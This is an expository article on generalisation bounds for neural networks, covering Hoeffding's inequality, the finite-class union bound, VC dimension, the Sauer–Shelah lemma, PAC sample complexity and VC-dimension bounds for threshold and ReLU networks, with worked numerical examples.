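# Covering numbers and VC dimension in generalisation bounds for neural networks

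## Training error, test error and the need to measure a class of functions

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an inequality that limits how far a trained model's error on new data can exceed its error on its training data. Much of the theory descends from *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971), and researchers have since applied it to many kinds of model, including neural networks. The classical way to prove such a bound is to measure how many different functions the model could compute with different parameter values. VC dimension and covering numbers are two such measures. Both address a difficulty that arises even in the simplest case, where a learner picks one function from a finite list.

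### The learning set-up

Suppose a program must label images as "cat" or "not a cat". The standard model assumes a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label. The training sample consists of n examples, (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n), each drawn independently from D. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independently and identically distributed" (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, *Understanding Machine Learning*). Real examples do not always satisfy it (Wu, 2025, *Generalization via Uniform Concentration*), but the bounds below depend on it.

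A loss function ℓ scores a prediction against the correct label. For classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Averaging the loss of a function f in two ways gives two errors:

- the training error, R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), which is the average over the n training examples;
- the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], which is the average over a fresh example from D.

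The generalisation gap is the difference R(f) − R̂(f). Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because D is unknown. Practitioners estimate R(f) with the test error, which is the average loss on a separate sample not used in training.

Any statement about the gap has to allow for an unlucky sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, but a learner happens to taste only bad ones. With ten papayas, the chance of this is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. A generalisation bound therefore holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, where the user picks the failure probability δ beforehand.

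### A neural network as a class of functions

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines a feed-forward network by an activation function, a directed graph without cycles, and a set of parameters: one weight for each edge and one bias for each unit. Each unit multiplies the values that reach it by the weights on their edges, sums the results, adds its bias and applies the activation function. The output unit does the same without the activation function. For two-way classification, the sign of its output determines the label.

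Three activation functions are common in the literature. The threshold function returns 1 if its input x is positive and 0 otherwise. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns max(0, x). The sigmoid returns 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and is a smooth version of the threshold function.

Four letters describe the size of a network. W is the number of parameters, including biases, although most authors just say "weights". U is the number of units that compute something, which excludes the inputs. L is the number of layers, which Bartlett and colleagues define as the length of the longest path through the graph, and h is the width, the number of units in a hidden layer. For example, a network that reads a five-by-five image could have 25 inputs, one hidden layer of width h = 37 and a single output. It would have 925 weights into the hidden layer, 37 hidden biases, 37 weights into the output and one output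 bias, so W = 1,000, U = 38 and L = 2.

A network's function class, H, is the set of all functions it can compute when its parameters vary and its graph and activation function stay fixed. Training selects one member of H.

### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed function

If we fix a function before seeing any data, the gap is easy to control. The training error is then an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and such averages stay close to their expectation. Wassily Hoeffding proved inequalities in 1963 that make this precise. Nobody improved on them until Talagrand supplied some missing factors in 1995, according to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004).

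Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, state the inequality for independent variables X_1, …, X_n, where each X_i lies between a_i and b_i:

P( Σ (X_i − E[X_i]) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ (b_i − a_i)² ).

When the X_i are losses between 0 and 1, the sum in the denominator is at most n. Setting t = nε turns the right-hand side into exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction, so the probability that the gap exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

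|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.0014. It does not depend on the distribution or on the complexity of f. The bound is therefore the same for a function with a billion weights as for a constant function, provided the weights were fixed before the examples were drawn.

The test error is a trustworthy estimate of the expected error because the function is fixed before the test examples are used. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the two differ by at most 0.014 with probability at least 0.95.

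### Why the inequality fails for a trained function

A trained network's weights, however, depend on the same examples used to compute its training error. Wu points out that if the choice of f depends on all n examples, the losses ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) are no longer independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them.

If the labels are fair coin flips, every classifier has an expected error of one half. A single classifier, fixed in advance, labels ten examples correctly with probability 1/1,024. If we instead pick the best of 1,024 classifiers that guess independently of one another, the chance that it makes no mistake on the ten examples is about 63%, but its expected error is still one half.

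If the class of functions is rich enough, the gap between training error and expected error can reach its maximum of 1. Daskalakis and colleagues draw inputs uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and consider the function that equals 1 on the sampled points and 0 everywhere else. Its average on the sample is 1 and its expectation is 0. If the correct label is always 1, this function is a classifier with a training error of 0 and an expected error of 1, however large the sample is. Such functions can also be found in familiar classes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include an exercise to prove that a polynomial with a threshold on its output can memorise a sample in the same way.

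Holding back a test set avoids the problem but leaves less data for training. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the sample, avoids it less cleanly. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, stresses that the training sets of different rounds overlap, so the gaps measured in those rounds depend on one another. For a classifier trained and scored on the full sample, Gorriz includes a separate bound with an explicit term to account for choosing the classifier after seeing the data. A held-out sample also measures the error of only one finished network, and gives no reason to expect that a network of a given size, trained on a given number of examples, will generalise at all.

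### The union bound over a finite class

The solution is to prove that the gap between training and test error is small for every function in H at once. This is stronger than necessary, but it ensures that the gap is small for whichever function training selects, regardless of how training works.

Let H contain finitely many functions, |H| of them. For each f in H, call a sample bad for f if the gap of f on that sample exceeds ε in absolute value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a bad sample for any one f to 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound, an elementary fact of probability, limits the chance that at least one of several events occurs to the sum of their separate probabilities. The chance that the sample is bad for at least one function in H is therefore at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least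 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) and the course notes *Generalization* (2024) both prove it this way. Wu's version is twice as large because it allows losses between −1 and 1. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so a modest search adds little to the bound. The notes give the example of someone who has 100 randomly initialised networks and, without training any, keeps the one that fits the data best. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043 for a single network and 0.064 for the best of the hundred.

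Training searches far more widely than that. If each of the 1,000 weights in the network above is stored in 32 bits, the weights have 2^32,000 possible settings. The network can therefore compute at most that many functions, so ln|H| is at most 32,000 × ln 2, about 22,181. With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the other term, ln(2/δ), is only 3.7. The sum divided by 2,000,000 is 0.0111, and its square root is about 0.105. If such a network mislabels 2% of its training examples, its expected error is at most 12.5%, whatever the distribution or training method.

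The guarantee is real but weak, since the bound is nearly eighty times as large as the one for a function fixed in advance. Almost all of the bound comes from the size of the class, so lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million leaves it at 0.105.

The bound is tighter for a network that makes no training errors. A function with an expected error above ε labels all n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). The same union bound then limits the expected error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, or about 0.022 in the example. Zhao explains that the rate is faster because the argument only has to rule out a bad function fitting every training example by luck, and does not have to estimate every function's error accurately.

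At 32 bits per weight and a million examples, the general version of the bound reaches 1 at about 90,000 weights. It is vacuous for larger networks because no error rate can exceed 1. It therefore needs at least eleven examples per weight to be informative. Wu likewise concludes that, for models with weights of any fixed precision, counting parameters gives a guarantee only when the model has few parameters relative to the data.

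### Uniform convergence, overfitting and underfitting

The finite-class bound is an instance of uniform convergence, the property that training and expected error are close for every function in the class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis contrast this property with Bernoulli's theorem, under which the frequency of a single event approaches its probability over many independent trials. They ask when the same holds for a whole class of events measured on one sample, so that the largest difference between frequency and probability in the class tends to zero as the sample grows. For a classifier f, the event is that f mislabels the example, its frequency is the training error of f, and its probability is the expected error. Uniform convergence can fail even in very simple cases, as they note, but the union bound establishes it for every finite class and every distribution.

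Uniform convergence controls overfitting, where a function does well on its training data and badly on new data. It does not guarantee a low training error. For example, a class satisfies uniform convergence if every function in it is wrong half the time on both the training data and new data.

What it does offer is a comparison with the best function available. Let f̂ be the function in H with the lowest training error and f* the one with the lowest expected error. The notes *Generalization* split the difference between their expected errors into three parts:

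R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f*)] + [R̂(f*) − R(f*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because f̂ minimises the training error. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between training and test error in the class. So the test error of f̂ is within twice the uniform bound of that of the best function in H, or within 0.21 for the 1,000-weight network. This assumes that training finds the minimiser, and it doesn't show how low the best function's test error is.

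*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. A learner observes that an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits these data, and so does x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which expands to a cubic that begins x³ − 4x². The first function belongs to the class of straight lines a_1·x + a_0, and the second to the class of cubics x³ − 4x² + a_1·x + a_0. Each class has 19² = 361 members, so the finite-class bound is the same for both.

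Suppose the true function is x and the inputs are uniform over the 19 numbers. A cubic from the second class can agree with x on at most three of them, so every function in that class has an expected error of at least 16/19, or about 84%. Given enough examples, its training error will be about as high, so the gap between the two errors is small, as the bound requires, but the predictor is useless. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class but doesn't identify which small class will fit the problem.

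### Real-valued weights and infinite classes

In the mathematical definition of a network the weights are real numbers, so the class is usually infinite. Then ln|H| is infinite too, and the finite-class bound gives no guarantee. Computers store numbers in finitely many bits, however, so every class is finite in practice, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this fact to apply the bound with 64-bit numbers. The resulting bound is valid, but it grows with the number of bits even when the extra precision hardly changes what the network can do. For example, moving the 1,000-weight network from 32 to 64 bits per weight doubles ln|H| and raises the bound from 0.105 to 0.149.

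The union bound is loose when functions in the class are similar. Two functions that agree on nearly every input have training errors far from their test errors on nearly the same samples, and the union bound counts the shared samples twice.

An infinite class of functions can still generalise. Daskalakis and colleagues introduce their memorising function with the remark that no infinite class admits a bound from finitely many examples, but the example shows this only for the class of all functions from the unit interval to itself. Later in the same notes, they bound the gap between training and test error for another infinite class, the functions that equal 1 on some interval of the real line and 0 outside it. The two classes differ in how many ways they can label a finite sample. Intervals can pick out only on the order of n² different subsets of n points, while unrestricted functions can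 pick out all 2^n. Counting labellings leads to the growth function and the VC dimension, and counting the functions needed to approximate the whole class leads to covering numbers.

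## Shattering, the growth function and VC dimension

Let H be a class of functions that take only the values 0 and 1, such as the classifiers that one network architecture can compute. Given m inputs, each function in H assigns a 0 or a 1 to every one of them, and the resulting string of m digits is a labelling. Only 2^m labellings of m points exist, so even an infinite class produces finitely many on a finite sample. Three definitions build on this count:

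- The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of distinct labellings that H can produce on m points, wherever the points lie.
- H shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of them.
- The VC dimension of H, written d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. It is infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

To prove that a class has VC dimension d, one must find a set of d points that it shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1 points. A simple example from Vapnik and Chervonenkis is the class of rays on the real line, functions that equal 1 up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it. Given m points, a ray labels the leftmost k of them 1 and the rest 0, for some k from 0 to m, so Π(m) = m + 1. Rays can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals shatter two points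 but not three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

| Class | Growth function Π(m) | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Rays on the line | m + 1 | 1 |
| Intervals on the line | m(m + 1)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| Half-planes | m² − m + 2 | 3 |
| Open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 | 2^m | infinite |

For a finite class, d is at most log₂|H|, since it takes 2^d different functions to shatter d points. The 1,000-weight network with 32-bit weights therefore has a VC dimension of at most 32,000. The VC dimension can be far below log₂|H|. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, consider linear classifiers whose k inputs are each 0 or 1. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) such classifiers, but their VC dimension is at most k + 1. For k = 1,000, log₂|H| is at least 499,500 and the VC dimension is at most 1,001.

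The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to VC dimension. The functions that equal 1 where sin(θx) is positive and 0 elsewhere have a single parameter, θ, but they shatter the first n of the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … for every n, so their VC dimension is infinite.

### Half-planes and Cover's count

A half-plane classifier assigns the label 1 to points on one side of a line and 0 to points on the other side. Half-planes can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on one line. Each labelling either gives all three points the same label or separates one of them from the other two, and a line can cut off any corner of a triangle.

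Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. Suppose first that no three of the points lie on a line. If they are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonally opposite pair from the other, because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. In both cases half-planes produce exactly 14 of the 16 labellings, and the two missing ones are reverses of each other. If three of the four points do lie on a line, no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one. Half-planes therefore have VC dimension 3.

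Thomas Cover gave the general count in 1965. In k dimensions, points are in general position if no k + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane, the analogue of a line or plane. As the post *Linear separability* (2015) sets out, the number of labellings that half-spaces produce on m such points is

2 · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, k)],

where C(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from a. For m = 4 and k = 2 this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The underlying geometry is much older. Cover and Efron trace it to a theorem that Steiner proved in two and three dimensions in 1826 and that Schläfli later generalised.

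Half-spaces in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1. They shatter the set of k + 1 points made up of the origin and the k points at distance 1 along the axes. A bias of +1/2 or −1/2 sets the label of the origin, and a weight of +1 or −1 on each axis then sets the label of the point on that axis. They cannot shatter any k + 2 points, because by Radon's theorem any such set splits into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane separates two such groups. A half-space classifier is a network with a single threshold unit, k weights and one bias, so its VC dimension equals its number of parameters, W, but the relation is more complicated for larger networks.

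Cover's formula also shows how quickly the fraction of labellings a class can produce falls as the sample grows. In ten dimensions, half-spaces produce all labellings of 11 points in general position, exactly half of the labellings of 22 points, and about 3 in 10,000 of the labellings of 44 points. For large samples, the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximate this decline with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, which passes one half where the number of points is twice the number of weights.

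### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The same decline occurs in every class of finite VC dimension. If H has VC dimension d, then for every m

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

and for m ≥ d the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The growth function equals 2^m up to m = d, and from then on a polynomial of degree d limits it. Nothing in between can happen: no class has a growth function that increases like 2^√m, for example.

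The proof is by induction on the number of points. Suppose we list all the labellings that H produces on m points and delete the last digit of each. A shortened labelling appears twice if H can extend it with both a 0 and a 1, and once otherwise. The original number of labellings is therefore the number of distinct shortened labellings plus the number that appear twice.

The distinct shortened labellings live on m − 1 points and shatter at most d of them, so the lemma for m − 1 points bounds their number. The labellings that appeared twice shatter at most d − 1 points, because if they shattered d points, H would shatter those and the deleted point, d + 1 in total. Adding the lemma's bounds for the two sets with Pascal's identity, C(m−1, i) + C(m−1, i−1) = C(m, i), gives the sum in the lemma. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) contains a compact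 version of this argument.

The simpler form, (em/d)^d, follows from the binomial theorem. Let a = d/m. Since a ≤ 1, multiplying the sum by a^d gives at most the sum of the terms C(m, i)a^i, which is at most (1 + a)^m ≤ e^(am) = e^d. Dividing by a^d bounds the original sum by (em/d)^d.

Growth changes from exponential to polynomial because restrictions accumulate across the sample. If H shatters no set of d + 1 points, then every group of d + 1 points in the sample has at least one pattern of labels that H cannot produce, and any labelling H produces on the whole sample must contain none of these missing patterns. With d = 11 and m = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings, of which H can produce at most 1.6 × 10^14 by the lemma. Doubling m squares the number of possible labellings but multiplies the bound (em/d)^d by only 2^11, or 2,048.

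Several people found the lemma independently. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) published proofs of results they had drafted in July 1966 and announced in a short note in 1968. Their bound is a polynomial of degree d + 1, one higher than necessary. Norbert Sauer proved the sharp form in 1972, and Saharon Shelah published the result in the same year, with credit to Micha Perles. The sharp form cannot be improved in general, because the class of all functions that equal 1 on at most d points attains it.

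Bottou (*In hindsight*, 2013) suspects that the discoveries were less independent than they look, and that the 1968 note and a review of it reached other mathematicians by word of mouth. Sauer told Bottou that the question came from Paul Erdős, but no longer remembered where Erdős said it had arisen. Sauer had also heard that Perles proved the lemma for Shelah, both forgot about it, and Shelah then asked Perles to prove it again.

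### The two-sample proof of uniform convergence

The lemma gives a finite number to use in place of |H|, but the union bound for finite classes still does not apply directly. Two functions that label the training sample identically have the same training error, but their expected errors can differ because expected error also depends on inputs outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis get around this with a second sample that exists only in the proof.

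Let R̂′(f) be the error of f on n further examples, independent of the first n. Suppose that on the first sample some function f in H has a gap larger than ε. The choice of f depends on the first sample but not on the second, so with respect to the second sample f counts as fixed in advance. Its error there has a variance of at most 1/(4n). Chebyshev's inequality, an older and cruder relative of Hoeffding's, then shows that R̂′(f) lies within ε/2 of R(f) with probability at least 1 − 1/(nε²), which is at least one half if n ≥ 2/ε². When this happens, the errors of f on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. It follows that

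P(some f in H has |R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 · P(some f in H has |R̂(f) − R̂′(f)| ≥ ε/2).

The right-hand side no longer contains the expected error. It involves only 2n examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other leaves all probabilities unchanged. We can therefore flip a fair coin for each of the n pairs and swap the two examples if it comes up heads.

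With the 2n examples fixed, only the coins are random. For a single function f, a pair contributes nothing to the difference R̂(f) − R̂′(f) if f is right on both examples or wrong on both. Otherwise it contributes +1/n or −1/n, depending on the coin. The difference is therefore a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, each between −1/n and 1/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, its absolute value is at least ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). Vapnik and Chervonenkis shuffle all 2n examples instead of exchanging them in pairs, and they get the same expression from a calculation that they omit, describing it as simple but long.

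Functions that label all 2n points identically make the same mistakes however the coins fall. The union bound therefore needs one term for each labelling of the 2n points, and there are at most Π(2n) of these. Together with the factor of 2 from the first step, this gives

P(some f in H has |R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

The Sauer–Shelah lemma decides whether the result is of any use. If H shatters sets of every size, Π(2n) is 2^(2n), which outgrows the exponential factor for every ε up to 1, and the right-hand side never becomes small. If d is finite, Π(2n) is at most (2en/d)^d, and the exponential factor eventually wins. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

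|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( 8(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

For half-spaces in ten dimensions, d = 11. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the term d ln(2en/d) is 118.9 and ln(4/δ) is 4.4. The square root of eight times their sum divided by n is about 0.099, so a linear classifier that mislabels 5% of the training examples has an expected error of at most 15%. The bound reaches 1 at about 525 examples and is vacuous for smaller samples.

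Much of this looseness comes from the proof. Replacing the Sauer–Shelah lemma with Cover's exact count lowers the bound only from 0.099 to 0.095. The factor of 8, where the finite-class bound has 1/2, loosens the bound more. If the 11 parameters have 32 bits each, the finite-class bound is 0.035, about a third of the VC bound. The VC bound is smaller only above 258 bits per parameter. Its advantage is that it does not depend on precision, so it remains finite for real-valued weights.

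For rays, Π(2n) = 2n + 1, and the theorem implies Glivenko's theorem, the classical result that the fraction of a sample below a cut-off converges to the true probability uniformly over all cut-offs.

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence under every distribution, but a particular distribution may require less. For instance, if the inputs take only ten different values, even a class of infinite VC dimension satisfies uniform convergence. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that uniform convergence holds for a given distribution D if and only if the logarithm of the number of labellings that H produces on a random sample of size n, averaged over samples and divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. The growth function replaces this average with the worst case, so one can compute it without knowing D.

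### Learnability and the number of examples

In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced a formal definition of learning, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner is any rule that turns a labelled sample into a classifier. In the realisable case, some function in H produces all the labels. H is learnable if there is a learner and a sample size, depending only on ε and δ, such that the learner's expected error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same sample size must work for every distribution of inputs and every labelling function in H.

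Blumer and colleagues proved that, leaving aside trivial classes and a mild technical condition, H is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. If d is finite, any learner that returns a function in H with no training errors succeeds once n is at least the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). If d is infinite, no learner succeeds, because on a set that H shatters, the labels of the observed points carry no information about the labels of the rest.

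The negative half of the theorem still allows some classes of infinite VC dimension to be learned with a sample size that depends on the function to be learned. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size works for all of it, but Blumer and colleagues describe a practical algorithm for this class whose sample size grows with the number of intervals in the function.

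*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) shows that the number of examples needed must grow with d. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples on some distribution, even with unlimited computing power. A second lower bound, from Blumer and colleagues, is ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ). For half-spaces in ten dimensions with ε = δ = 0.01, the larger lower bound is 456 examples and the upper bound is about 91,000, so the theory determines the sample size much less precisely than it determines how the sample size scales.

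A factor of log(1/ε) also separated the upper and lower bounds for decades. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it and established that the optimal sample size in the realisable case is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Hanneke's learner takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that three classifiers are enough, each trained on a separate third of the data. Voting or some similar device is necessary because, according to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), a learner that merely picks a function with no training errors needs the extra logarithm for some classes and distributions.

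In the agnostic case the labels need not come from H, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best function in H. The optimal sample size is then proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

as Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, reports. Halving ε thus quadruples the sample size, where in the realisable case it only doubles it. Here, choosing the function with the lowest training error is optimal. The two-sample proof gives this result with an extra logarithmic factor, which Michel Talagrand removed in 1994 with a finer argument called chaining. Noise in the labels is not the only reason for the slower rate. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, cite a 2014 result that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d needs on the order of d/ε² examples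 even if a fixed function outside H determines every label.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled the cases in between. Their learner has an expected error of at most

R(f*) + c · [ √( R(f*)(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ],

where f* is the best function in H and c is a constant. Up to that constant no learner can do better. If R(f*) is zero, only the faster term remains.

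These bounds have optimal rates, but their constants are too large for them to be useful in practice. The constant c is 7 × 10^8, so for half-spaces in ten dimensions with δ = 0.05 the bound is vacuous below roughly ten billion examples. The agnostic bound that *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* derives by chaining has a constant of 2^16. It requires about 96 million examples to come within 0.1 of the best half-space, while the older two-sample bound requires about 447,000, despite its unnecessary logarithm.

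### One guarantee for every distribution and every algorithm

The two-sample bound makes no assumption about D, so the 0.099 for half-spaces holds for both medical measurements and random noise. Like the finite-class bound, it also makes no assumption about training, so it holds even for an algorithm that searches for the function with the largest gap. Blumer and colleagues point out that their own bound likewise applies to the perceptron algorithm, linear programming and any other method that finds a half-space with no training errors.

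The drawback of this generality is that the guarantee is the same for any two algorithms that search the same class, even if one reliably finds functions that generalise better. It is also the same for an easy distribution as for the hardest one.

The guarantee also covers only functions in H. A majority vote of three half-spaces is usually not a half-space, so the optimal learners for the realisable case, which use majority votes, fall outside the guarantee and need separate proofs. Mathiasen and colleagues note that uniform convergence does not give the optimal rate in the realisable case.

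For ordinary 0/1-valued classes, finite VC dimension, learnability and uniform convergence under every distribution are equivalent. This equivalence no longer holds if functions may be undefined on some inputs, for example near the boundary of a half-space. Zou explains that these classes are still learnable exactly when their VC dimension is finite, but that choosing the function with the lowest training error may fail, so a different kind of learner is needed.

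## Upper bounds on the VC dimension of neural networks

Applying the two-sample bound to a network requires its VC dimension, d, or an upper bound on d. The number of weights alone does not determine d, so the usual proofs count labellings. They bound the number of labellings that the network can produce on any m inputs as its weights vary, then find an m for which this bound is below 2^m. The network then cannot shatter any set of m inputs, so d < m.

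### Threshold networks

In a network of threshold units, each unit outputs 0 or 1, so it produces its own labelling of the m inputs. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, bound the network's VC dimension by multiplying the numbers of labellings that the units can produce. Thomas Cover published a bound of the same order in 1968.

Put the units in an order such that each receives values only from the inputs and from earlier units, and let w_1, …, w_U be their numbers of parameters. The first unit is a half-space classifier with VC dimension w_1, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can label the m inputs in at most (em/w_1)^(w_1) ways. Each of these labellings gives the second unit a definite set of m points to classify, and it can label them in at most (em/w_2)^(w_2) ways. Continuing through all the units and multiplying gives, for m ≥ W,

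Π(m) ≤ (em/w_1)^(w_1) · … · (em/w_U)^(w_U) ≤ (Uem/W)^W.

The second inequality holds because, for a given total W, the product is largest when every unit has the same number of parameters, W/U. At m = 2W log₂(eU) the last expression is smaller than 2^m, so

d ≤ 2W log₂(eU).

The VC dimension of a network of threshold units therefore exceeds its number of parameters by at most a logarithmic factor. If the 38 units of the 1,000-weight network are threshold units, its VC dimension is at most 13,381. Counting the network's possible settings at 32 bits per weight gave a looser upper bound of 32,000.

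Baum and Haussler also consider training methods that set most of the weights to zero, without knowing in advance which will remain non-zero. Each choice of remaining connections gives a smaller network, so the total number of labellings is at most the bound for one such network times the number of choices. Let E be the number of connections in the original network, and let W and U now count only the parameters and units that remain in use. The growth function is then at most (UEem/W)^W, and the same calculation as before gives d ≤ 2W log₂(eUE). Not knowing which connections will remain therefore adds only a factor of E inside the logarithm. For example, a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 threshold units and one output has 88,500 connections and 201 biases, and its VC dimension is at most 1.61 million. If at most 5,000 of the connections may be non-zero, the bound falls to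 about 266,000.

### Warren's lemma

A ReLU unit outputs real numbers, so on m fixed inputs the first unit can pass infinitely many different sets of values to the second, and multiplying the counts for each unit no longer gives a finite total. Baum and Haussler conjectured that similar bounds would hold for real-valued units such as sigmoids, but depth affects the VC dimension of networks of these units in a way that it does not for threshold networks.

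The way round the difficulty is to treat the weights as the variables. With the inputs x_1, …, x_m fixed, the network's output on x_j is a function of its W parameters, and a labelling is a list of the signs of m such functions. For polynomials, Hugh Warren limited the number of such lists in 1968. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, applied this result to VC dimension. In the slightly sharper form that Bartlett and colleagues use, Warren's lemma concerns m polynomials of degree at most r in v variables, with v ≤ m. As the variables range over all real values, the list that records which polynomials are positive takes at most

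2(2emr/v)^v

different forms.

With one variable, the reason is that a polynomial of degree r that is not zero everywhere has at most r roots. So m such polynomials cut the line into at most mr + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. In two variables, a polynomial of degree 1 is zero along a straight line, and a hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Warren's lemma gives an upper bound of 147,781 sign lists in this case, which is loose but tiny compared with the 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists. The number of variables sets the exponent in the bound, while the number of polynomials and their degree appear only in the base.

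### Splitting the weight space layer by layer

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise polynomial in its weights, because each unit switches between two formulas. It is a single polynomial on any region of weight space where no unit switches on any of the m inputs. Bartlett and colleagues build such regions one layer at a time. Let h_i be the number of units in layer i, and let W_i be the total number of parameters in layers 1 to i.

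For a fixed input x_j, a first-layer unit receives w·x_j + b, which is a polynomial of degree 1 in the parameters w and b. With h_1 units and m inputs, there are mh_1 such polynomials in W_1 variables. By Warren's lemma, they have at most 2(2emh_1/W_1)^(W_1) sign lists. We group parameter settings with the same sign list into a region, which divides the weight space into at most that many regions. Throughout a region, each first-layer unit is either active on x_j and outputs w·x_j + b, or inactive and outputs 0.

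Within each of these regions, every second-layer unit multiplies first-layer outputs by its own weights, so its incoming sum is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the W_2 parameters of the first two layers. The signs of these mh_2 polynomials split the region into at most 2(2em · 2h_2/W_2)^(W_2) smaller regions, in each of which the sign of every second-layer unit's incoming sum is also fixed. The polynomials differ between first-layer regions, but the same bound applies to each region.

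Each further layer raises the degree by one. After the last hidden layer, the output on each x_j is a polynomial of degree at most L in all W parameters, and a final use of Warren's lemma counts the signs of these m outputs. Multiplying the counts gives

Π(m) ≤ ∏ 2(2em · i·h_i / W_i)^(W_i),

where the product runs over the layers i = 1, …, L.

### Theorem 6 and the effective depth

Two abbreviations shorten the formula. The effective depth is L̄ = (W_1 + … + W_L)/W, and R = h_1 + 2h_2 + … + Lh_L is a count of units in which a unit in layer i counts i times. (This R is a plain number, unrelated to the expected error R(f).) The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then turns the product into

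Π(m) ≤ 2^L · (2emR/(L̄W))^(L̄W).

Putting m = d, where Π(d) = 2^d, and taking logarithms gives

d ≤ L + L̄W log₂(2eRd/(L̄W)).

The unknown d appears on both sides, but on the right only inside a logarithm, which grows too slowly to keep up. Solving for d gives Theorem 6 of Bartlett and colleagues for ReLU networks with more than two units:

d ≤ L + L̄W log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)).

The right-hand side is of order L̄W log U, and at most of order WL log W. Some networks have a VC dimension close to this rate. The same bound holds for the pseudo-dimension, the counterpart of VC dimension for real-valued functions.

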